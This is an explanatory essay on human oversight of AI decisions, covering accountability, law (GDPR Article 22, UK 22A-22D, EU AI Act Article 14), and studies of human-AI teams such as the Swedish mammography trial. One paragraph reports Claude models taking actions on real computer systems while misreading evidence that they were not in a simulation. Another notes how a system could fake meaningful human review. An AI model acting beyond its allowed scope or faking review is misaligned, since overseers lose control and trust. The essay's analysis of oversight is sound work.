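Weizenbaum also thought that some work depends on respect, understanding or love between people, which a machine cannot offer because it has never lived a human life. A defendant, for example, may want to be sentenced by someone who knows what ten years in prison would mean. This reason holds however much computers improve, but it applies to fewer decisions, since hardly anyone needs such understanding from whoever calculates their tax bill. Human officials can also be cold, and a judge with forty cases to hear in a morning may have little time to understand each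 defendant. People might therefore want a person to decide, but that person may not give them the understanding they want.

He also worried about computer systems so large that nobody understands them. Officials can act on the output of such a system and feel that the decision was not really theirs, which would be a problem even if the output were wise.

### Somebody has to be accountable

IBM apparently had the same worry. In *AI decision-making*, an article on the company's website, Bonderud (2025) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The slide with these words has become popular with people who object to AI.

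The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations routinely separate the two. A bank answers for a cash machine that pays out the wrong amount, and Alice answers for the trades her agent makes because she owns the agent. The slide therefore supports a weaker rule, that nobody should let a computer make a decision unless some person or company will answer for it.

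Even the weaker rule is hard to apply when many people contributed to the outcome. Bonderud describes a crash in April 2024 in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. The driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car, admitted to looking at a phone, and police arrested the driver. But the software had also failed to detect the motorcyclist, and regulators had perhaps not tested it thoroughly enough. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

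The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody to blame. People normally answer for a machine because they can know roughly what it will do and can control it. But a machine that learns picks up much of its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. If it hurts someone, it seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

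The obvious reply is that somebody chose to run an unpredictable machine. A tiger's keeper can't predict whom it will bite, but can still be legally liable for the bite, however strong the cage was. The plant's owners may not know which leak their computer will misjudge, but if tests show that it misjudges one in fifty, they know what sort of harm they are risking.

This closes the gap for compensation but not fully for blame, because an owner who took every reasonable precaution has done nothing wrong. How much that matters is less clear. A family whose house is burned down by lightning also has nobody to blame, and manages with insurance. But lightning doesn't choose between the villagers and the staff, and someone who suffered because of a choice may reasonably want to hear from a person who could have arranged things differently.

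### The person nearest the machine

An easy way to make somebody accountable is to put a person next to the computer and call the decision theirs, but that person may then take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

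One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where a light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The valve had stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A paid operator sat at the wheel and had been told to hold her hands just above it and her foot just above the brake, because touching either would switch off the automation.

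| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down, allegedly at a phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The system classes the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers |
| 1.5 | The system first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | The system warns the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

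A warning of 0.2 seconds gives a person only about enough time to start reacting. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged the operator and not the company.

The operator was partly to blame, since someone watching the road might well have braked in time. But Uber designed a job that required a person to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do, and people are bad at that. It would be fairer to ask what each party could have done differently, and Uber could have done a good deal.

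Critics see the same pattern in office work. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies expect their reviewers to take responsibility for decisions but give them strict instructions and no power over the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) finds that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users. If the person is in the loop for accountability, this arrangement defeats the purpose, because the people who could fix the system no longer have much reason to do so.

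### Being heard, and the case against a human decision

So far the person in the loop has been somebody who works with the computer, but the person the decision affects has interests too. Suppose a bank's computer refuses a woman a loan because it has confused her with a neighbour of the same name. She needs to find out about the mistake, explain it and get the decision changed. Many people would go further and say she has a right to have a human decide.

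In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined whether people should have a general right to a human decision. He considered whether human decisions are more accurate, whether they give people more chance to take part and to hear reasons, whether they treat people more as individuals, and whether machine decisions do wider harm. He concluded that none of these grounds justifies a general right. He argued that people would do better with an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let them challenge errors, discrimination and breaches of privacy in the system itself.

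The strongest point in Huq's favour is that bad human decisions also do harm. Suppose the bank's computer wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 reliable applicants, and its loan officers wrongly refuse 60. A law that made the officers decide every case would deny loans to 20 more reliable applicants per 1,000, and those applicants would never know that the law had affected them. A human's reasoning is also not always easier to inspect than a computer's. An officer who refuses an applicant because of their accent can give a respectable reason afterwards, and may even believe it.

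In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after Fitts's old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something and add a person to make up for it. But people and machines don't combine as neatly as the lists suggest, and adding a person can make a good system worse.

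A right of appeal avoids much of the problem. If the computer decides first and an officer reviews only contested refusals, the officer might approve 15 of the 40 wrongly refused applicants, leaving 25. Some unreliable applicants would also win appeals, and the bank would lose some money on them, but it could compare that loss with the benefit.

A second computer could resolve a case of mistaken identity by reading the woman's letter and correcting the file. A human reviewer is harder to replace when the woman objects to the rule itself rather than to how it was applied. If the bank treats a career break to look after a dying parent as a sign of unreliability, the computer may have applied that policy perfectly. Her complaint is with whoever is in charge of the policy, and someone with the power to change it should have to reply. A right to that reply is narrower than a right to a human decision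 in every case, but probably more useful.

### Three ways to be in the loop

Whether the person in the loop can fairly answer for a decision depends on how much they could affect it. Chiodo and colleagues try to make this precise using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an ordinary computer program that can stop at certain points, write down a question *w*, and receive an answer *f*(*w*) from outside. The answers can come from any source, and Chiodo and colleagues let a person supply them.

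Some of the questions may be a waste of the person's time. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a *real query* as one where the person's answer can lead the program to at least two different final outputs. They also let the person stop the program at any question, but stopping doesn't count as one of the outputs. This gives them three arrangements, which they illustrate with a program that plans car journeys:

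| Arrangement | What the driver does | Real queries | Name in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Takes the one route on offer, or ignores it | None | Total function |
| Endpoint action | Chooses between, say, the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient | One, at the very end | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | Asks to visit a sibling, then answers questions about when, with whom and what to bring | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | Turing reduction |

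In trivial monitoring, the program computes its answer without the person, who can only block it. In endpoint action, the program does some of the work, then hands over to the person for good. In involved interaction, the person and the program pass work back and forth, and the program might suggest taking the train or visiting nearer the sibling's birthday.

The theory explains why the extra exchanges matter. If the questions are a fixed list, the program could in principle ask them all at once. Twenty yes-or-no questions would become a single choice from 2²⁰ (about a million) options, which is equivalent in theory, though unworkable for a person. But if each question depends on earlier answers and nobody knows how many questions there will be, no single list can replace the conversation.

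This classification can group together operators at different levels on the scale of automation. An operator who must approve the computer's plan is at level 5 and one who can only veto it is at level 6, but both are trivial monitors because neither can change the plan. "Trivial" is slightly unfair here, since the power to stop the venting would matter a lot to the villagers. That power is worth less if the pressure is still rising, because stopping the computer is then also a dangerous decision and the operator needs another plan.

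More human involvement does not guarantee a better outcome either. Chiodo and colleagues class the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019 as endpoint action, although it used no AI. The alarm sent the monitoring office a short message that did not give the fire's exact location. The employee on duty, working alone on his third day, sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Staff called the fire brigade more than half an hour after the first alarm. A human had the decisive role throughout but lacked the information and training to perform it well.

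It is also hard for an outsider to check which arrangement a company has. A system could send its human reviewer many questions that it could answer without help, such as "What is 1+1?", or send a serious question and then proceed without using the answer. An auditor who only counted the questions would not detect either problem.

### Does more involvement make blame harder to assign?

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives people more chances to spot problems and bring in their own values. But they claim it comes with an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. For example, a computer might ask a loan officer whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, and then what to use in place of a missing credit history. Each answer affects the next question, which in turn affects how the officer sees the case. If the bank wrongly refuses the loan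 after ten exchanges, it may be impossible to work out whose mistake it was. With endpoint action, the officer makes a single choice that is easy to identify afterwards.

The difficulty is real, but "unavoidable" is too strong. The argument relies on the fact that a process with more branches is harder to predict, but explaining an outcome afterwards is different from predicting it. Nobody can predict the course of a chess game, yet anyone can replay the moves afterwards and find the blunder. Chiodo and colleagues reply that a log of the exchanges may not reveal how much each one mattered. However, the bank could rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether it still refuses the applicant. This would settle some cases but not all, because the officer might also have answered the later questions differently.

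A court can divide damages among several parties even when nobody can tell which of them caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues point to British workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No doctor could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure owed 30% of the damages. Later that year, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full sum from any of the employers. Either rule could work for AI, with the developer and the company that uses the system in place of the employers, and neither requires a loan officer to take the blame unfairly.

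### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan or job application could qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

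Companies can try to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a person who had been refused a loan wanted SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain its score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say the other was responsible, and Article 22 would protect nobody. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a lender who looks only at the score seems to be taking a final action but is only monitoring.

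Regulators have tried to clarify what a person has to do. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drew on research, court rulings and its staff's experience to set out when human intervention could be meaningful. *Better together* notes that the Court of Justice has linked meaningful intervention to the fairness of automated decisions as well as their accuracy.

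The UK has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which appear in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. They work like this:

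- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.
- **Article 22B** restricts such decisions mainly when they use sensitive data, such as health records. They then need explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest.
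- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for every significant decision of this kind that uses personal data. The person must be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- **Article 22D** lets a minister define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, with Parliament's approval.

A British bank can therefore let a computer refuse loans without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it avoids sensitive data and offers the safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, has criticised the change for weakening people's protection. But the new law emphasises appeal instead of prohibition, an approach that the numbers in the loan example roughly support. Whether it works depends on whether people learn of the decision and find the appeal worth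 making.

LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), which advises London's councils, describes the awkward double role that the person in the loop has under both laws. Organisations must offer human review as a safeguard after an automated decision. Human involvement also determines whether the decision was solely automated, and the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* explains that the rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. An organisation that puts a person in the process can therefore avoid the duty under these articles to let people contest the result.

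*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages companies to advertise a human in the loop without explaining what the human does, much as some companies exaggerate how green they are. The paper cites the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which gave companies a reason to say that a human played a role in their systems because it would have excluded such systems.

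Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

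None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

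The delay leaves time to work out what "effective" means. Melanie Fink (summarised by Leiden University, 2026) sorts the requirements into the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and the environment they work in. She warns against assuming that a human in the loop makes decisions safer or fairer. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has specified who this person is. McClune writes that in many companies it is a former employee who lost their job to the software and returned as a contractor to supervise it.

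### When a person's presence is not enough

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, made a similar criticism of UK law. It found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that having a human in the loop does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. A reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach an objective view rather than one simply shaped by the computer's output. This standard is hard to meet because the output is usually the first thing the reviewer sees.

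The Committee also thought that the wrong parties were being held responsible. AI developers can use their contracts to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and less ability to find faults. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) lists the Committee's recommendations, which include a dedicated AI bill with duties for everyone in the supply chain, prior approval for some high-risk systems, a single regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing, and stronger rules on automated decisions. These recommendations address the same complaint as Elish's, but they are meant to protect small organisations and the public as well as individual operators. They are not law, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline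 to respond has passed without any commitments.

Tom Crick, the chief scientific adviser at the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, wrote about the report in a personal capacity. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) proposes three tests of whether human involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. If an arrangement fails any of them, the human in the loop may only disguise that the computer is deciding.

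Controllability depends on whether the responsible person gets the right information in time, understands how the system can fail, and can technically intervene. The Uber operator's 0.2 seconds would not be enough. Authority requires that the person is allowed to disagree with the computer and can do so in practice. A loan officer with an override button might lack that practical freedom if her manager asks for a written explanation every time she uses it. Contestability requires that the person affected by the decision knows a computer was involved, understands enough to challenge its part, and has somewhere effective to take the challenge.

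Most discussions of the loop are about operators, so adding this last test is an improvement. It also catches a case that the other tests miss, where a chemical plant gives its operator excellent information and complete authority over the computer but leaves the villagers with no way to object. However, none of the tests requires the decision to be good, so an arrangement could pass all of them and still give people worse results than the computer would alone. Crick notes that Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight and found that they often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

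### Decisions by superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about a much larger kind of delegation: whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

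Amodei rejected the Axios report's suggestion, calling it "absurd" to say that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, November 2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is similar to the one between an agent whose authority somebody can revoke and an agent that answers to nobody. People can let a car drive itself, even though lives depend on it, and still change the rules of the road or ban the car. The boundary is less clear when computers complete many tasks. If they assessed every benefit claim in a country, each decision would be a task, but together the decisions would make up much of the country's welfare policy. Elected politicians could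 keep the formal power to change that policy but find that no official still understood it well enough to do so.

A few days later, on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has suggested that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so the Joint Committee will probably have to wait for one.

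## Do people and computers together decide better than either alone?

Most people who defend the human in the loop think that humans improve AI's decisions, and they have sensible practical reasons. Someone can also want humans to keep control of AI without believing this.

### What a person might add

A person may have information that the computer lacks. The operator at the chemical plant might know that a contractor was welding next to the tank that morning, even though nobody recorded it. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. Suppose an equation uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to put the chance that he will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Any sensible person who then learned that he had just broken his leg would abandon that prediction.

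The computer may also meet conditions that its designers did not foresee. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the example of a model that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In an independent test, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means always rating patients with sepsis as higher-risk than patients without it. Routine use had not revealed the problem, even though doctors were there to notice it. A doctor who sees one bad warning at a time presumably can't tell that the model gives too many.

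The computer may also be wrong about what the task is. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models acted on real computer systems after their instructions described a simulation. It concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. The people running the tests had made the same mistake, so a human in the loop would have helped only by looking at that evidence afresh.

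So a person could help in several ways. Whether people do help also depends on how often they overrule a computer that was right.

### Experts against formulas

The broken leg example comes from Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that mostly shows experts doing badly. Meehl collected 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one was about what counted, that compared experts' predictions with those of a simple statistical formula. They predicted such things as how students would do at college or whether parolees would reoffend. In all but one study, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

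Later research supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The two roughly tied in the rest, but a formula is usually cheaper than an expert. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though an interview is where one would expect a person to notice a broken leg.

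In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) explain the result mainly by consistency. A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, while an expert's answer may vary with mood, illness or forgetfulness. A model can therefore outperform the experts who trained it. Some of the variation in experts' answers is useful because it reflects real knowledge of unusual cases, but if most of it is inconsistency, the formula is more accurate. People who look for exceptions to a formula tend to find many, and many of those turn out not to be real exceptions.

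These studies compared experts with formulas, so they don't show how well experts decide when they can see the formula's answer. An expert who mostly follows the formula, and departs from it only for a strong reason, ought to do better than the formula alone.

### Better than a person, worse than the computer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI together do better than either alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results in all.

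People and computers show complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. This is a harder test than whether AI helps people. If a person scores 60%, a computer 80% and the pair 75%, working with the computer raises the person's score by 15 points, but the pair fails the test because the computer scores higher alone.

To combine results from very different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used a standard measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

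*g* = (pair's average score − average score of whoever it is compared with) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If it is 10 points on a test, a *g* of 0.5 means that the pair scored 5 points higher. The pairs did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the computer did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

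The average combines very different results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One research team asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, with advice from an AI system that was 73% accurate at each task. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the advice, which is worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the advice, which is better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. That seems plausible, though the two tasks also differ in other ways that might explain the results.

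The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creating was not, since it rested on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit pairs because it needs ideas but also involves a lot of routine filling-in, which the AI can do.

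This is mildly encouraging for open-ended problems, because solving them is more like creating than choosing. But if human-computer pairs mainly benefit when the person is at least as good as the computer, their advantage in creative work should shrink as computers get better at it.

Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also a little harsh, because the higher scorer's lead may be partly luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people might supervise very capable AI, reports that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

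The same paper cites less encouraging evidence from Liu and colleagues (2021), who tested whether people help when something unexpected happens. In three difficult tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone, even on examples unlike those it had learned from.

### Has generative AI changed this?

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and it typically offered a prediction that a person could accept or reject. People might work better with a modern chatbot because they can argue with it, ask it for reasons or give it part of the job.

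Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their work with experiments on generative AI and got much the same answer.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Pair compared with people alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 |
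| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

Only 54 of the newer experiments also tested the AI alone, and they may not be typical. Leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the loss to −0.20, but the loss is still statistically significant. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it were presumably out of date by October 2026.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The human authors checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from a different company also checked samples. Its decisions matched 90% of the original ones about which abstracts looked relevant and 83% of those about which papers to include. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked for them. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks a sanity check and want larger, independent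 ones.

Pairs did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits a complaint in the 2024 analysis that researchers had hardly tried dividing the work. In more than 95% of the arrangements it covered, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

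In one medical trial, physicians gained almost nothing from using a computer that scored higher than they did. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial, in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Sánchez, GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

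Other groups benefit far more. In a 2026 trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students tried to diagnose diseases of the joints and immune system. Those with a language model got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, and those without got 32.4%. In one case, none of the students without the model got the diagnosis right, but 85% of those with it did. These figures are a good reason to let students use AI, but they don't show whether the students improved on its answers or just copied them.

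*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment on radiology cases, found that the format of a model's advice had a large overall effect on doctors' accuracy. The model's standard answer raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 11.8, and a list of possible diagnoses did no better. The earlier of the two meta-analyses found that explanations made no significant difference, while the newer one associates them with larger gains over people alone.

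Practice might help more than explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people few chances to learn, such as being told whether their decisions were right. People who never hear the results can't work out when to trust an adviser, human or computer. Human–computer pairs did somewhat better in the experiments that gave feedback, though the evidence is tentative.

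How people use the AI also seems to matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates that working with Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, raised people's scores by 16 percentage points over working alone, and that working with GPT-4o raised them by 24. The gains were linked to asking the AI for useful information and checking its answers for errors, not to accepting them passively.

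### Breast screening in Sweden

Nearly all these results come from experiments in which little depended on the answer. Wilson, Natali and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, found that few medical studies test a doctor and a computer together in a real clinic. They cite a review of about 2,200 papers that applied machine learning to Covid-19. The review concluded that none of the models it identified had potential clinical use.

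Breast screening is an exception. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the final results.

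According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to look at. It did not diagnose anyone. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms had a single reader. If the other 10% had two, the average was 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction in reading workload.

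Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Both groups gave the all-clear to 98.5% of women without cancer, so the radiologists with AI support did not raise more false alarms.

The result for interval cancers was less certain. These are cancers that screening missed or could not yet detect, and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of a woman's final one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the other (about 93), a reduction of 12%. But with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

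That uncertainty affects how to read the 80.5%. The researchers calculated the detection rate from the known cancers, meaning those found at screening plus the interval cancers. An earlier report on the same women, which Sánchez summarises, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers gives about 8.0 per 1,000 with AI and 6.8 without. Because the women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the extra cancers found with AI support would therefore not have been found within two years without it.

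Finding those cancers early could save lives if they would otherwise have spread, but treating a cancer that would never have caused harm does not help the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. That view is reasonable, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had unnecessary treatment.

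The trial is good evidence for dividing the work this way. It compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who didn't, which is the comparison a hospital needs if it plans to keep its radiologists. It didn't test whether radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

Other screening programmes divide the work differently. In one Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither of the first two had flagged it. This beat ordinary double reading but did not reduce the number of readings. Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0, and had fewer false alarms. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with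 AI and 5.7 without. Neither the Danish nor the German comparison assigned women at random, so other differences may explain some of the gain.

### When a reviewer does more harm than good

Many companies use a simpler arrangement than Sweden's, in which the computer decides every case and a person checks its answers. Whether the checking helps depends on three numbers. Suppose the computer is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also spoils a share *f* of its right ones by changing them to something wrong. Review adds *ec* right answers per case and removes (1 − *e*)*f*, so it improves accuracy only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, that is

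*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose a computer decides 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the 100 errors gains 50 right answers. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 3% of the 900 answers that were already right, 27 are lost and the net gain is 23. But if the reviewer wrongly changes 8% of them, 72 are lost, and the review leaves 22 fewer right answers than the computer would have produced alone.

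The reviewer has to be more careful when the computer is better. The last column of this table is for a hypothetical reviewer who catches half of the computer's errors.

| Computer's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | *c*/*f* must exceed | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 0.5% |

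If a computer gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, a reviewer who corrects 5 of its 10 errors but wrongly changes 6 of its correct answers leaves 11 errors, one more than the computer made alone.

This helps to explain why pairs so often do worse than a good AI system. In the experiments with birds and hotel reviews, the AI got 27% of cases wrong. For the pair to match the AI alone, people had to correct its errors at 2.7 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. With the birds, the pair got 17 more cases right per 100 than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, the pair got 4 fewer right per 100, so people must have changed at least 4 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any errors.

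Under the formula, a reviewer can improve the results even if they are less accurate than the computer. Someone who would get only 60% right alone can still improve on a computer that gets 90% right, as long as they change its answer only when they know about something like a broken leg. Reviewers also don't have to look at every case, and *e* is much higher if the system sends them only the cases where the computer is likely to be wrong.

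It matters whether the reviewer and the computer make different mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that their judgements may be correlated, because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A scientist who learned a false claim from the same papers as the model will approve the model's error even after a careful review, so *c* in the formula will be low.

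In real workplaces, *c* and *f* also change with the computer's error rate. People who have seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop looking closely, so *c* could fall just when, according to the table, *f* must become tiny.

The formula also treats every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. If an uncorrected error costs *A* and a spoiled answer costs *B*, review reduces the total harm when

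*ecA* > (1 − *e*)*fB*

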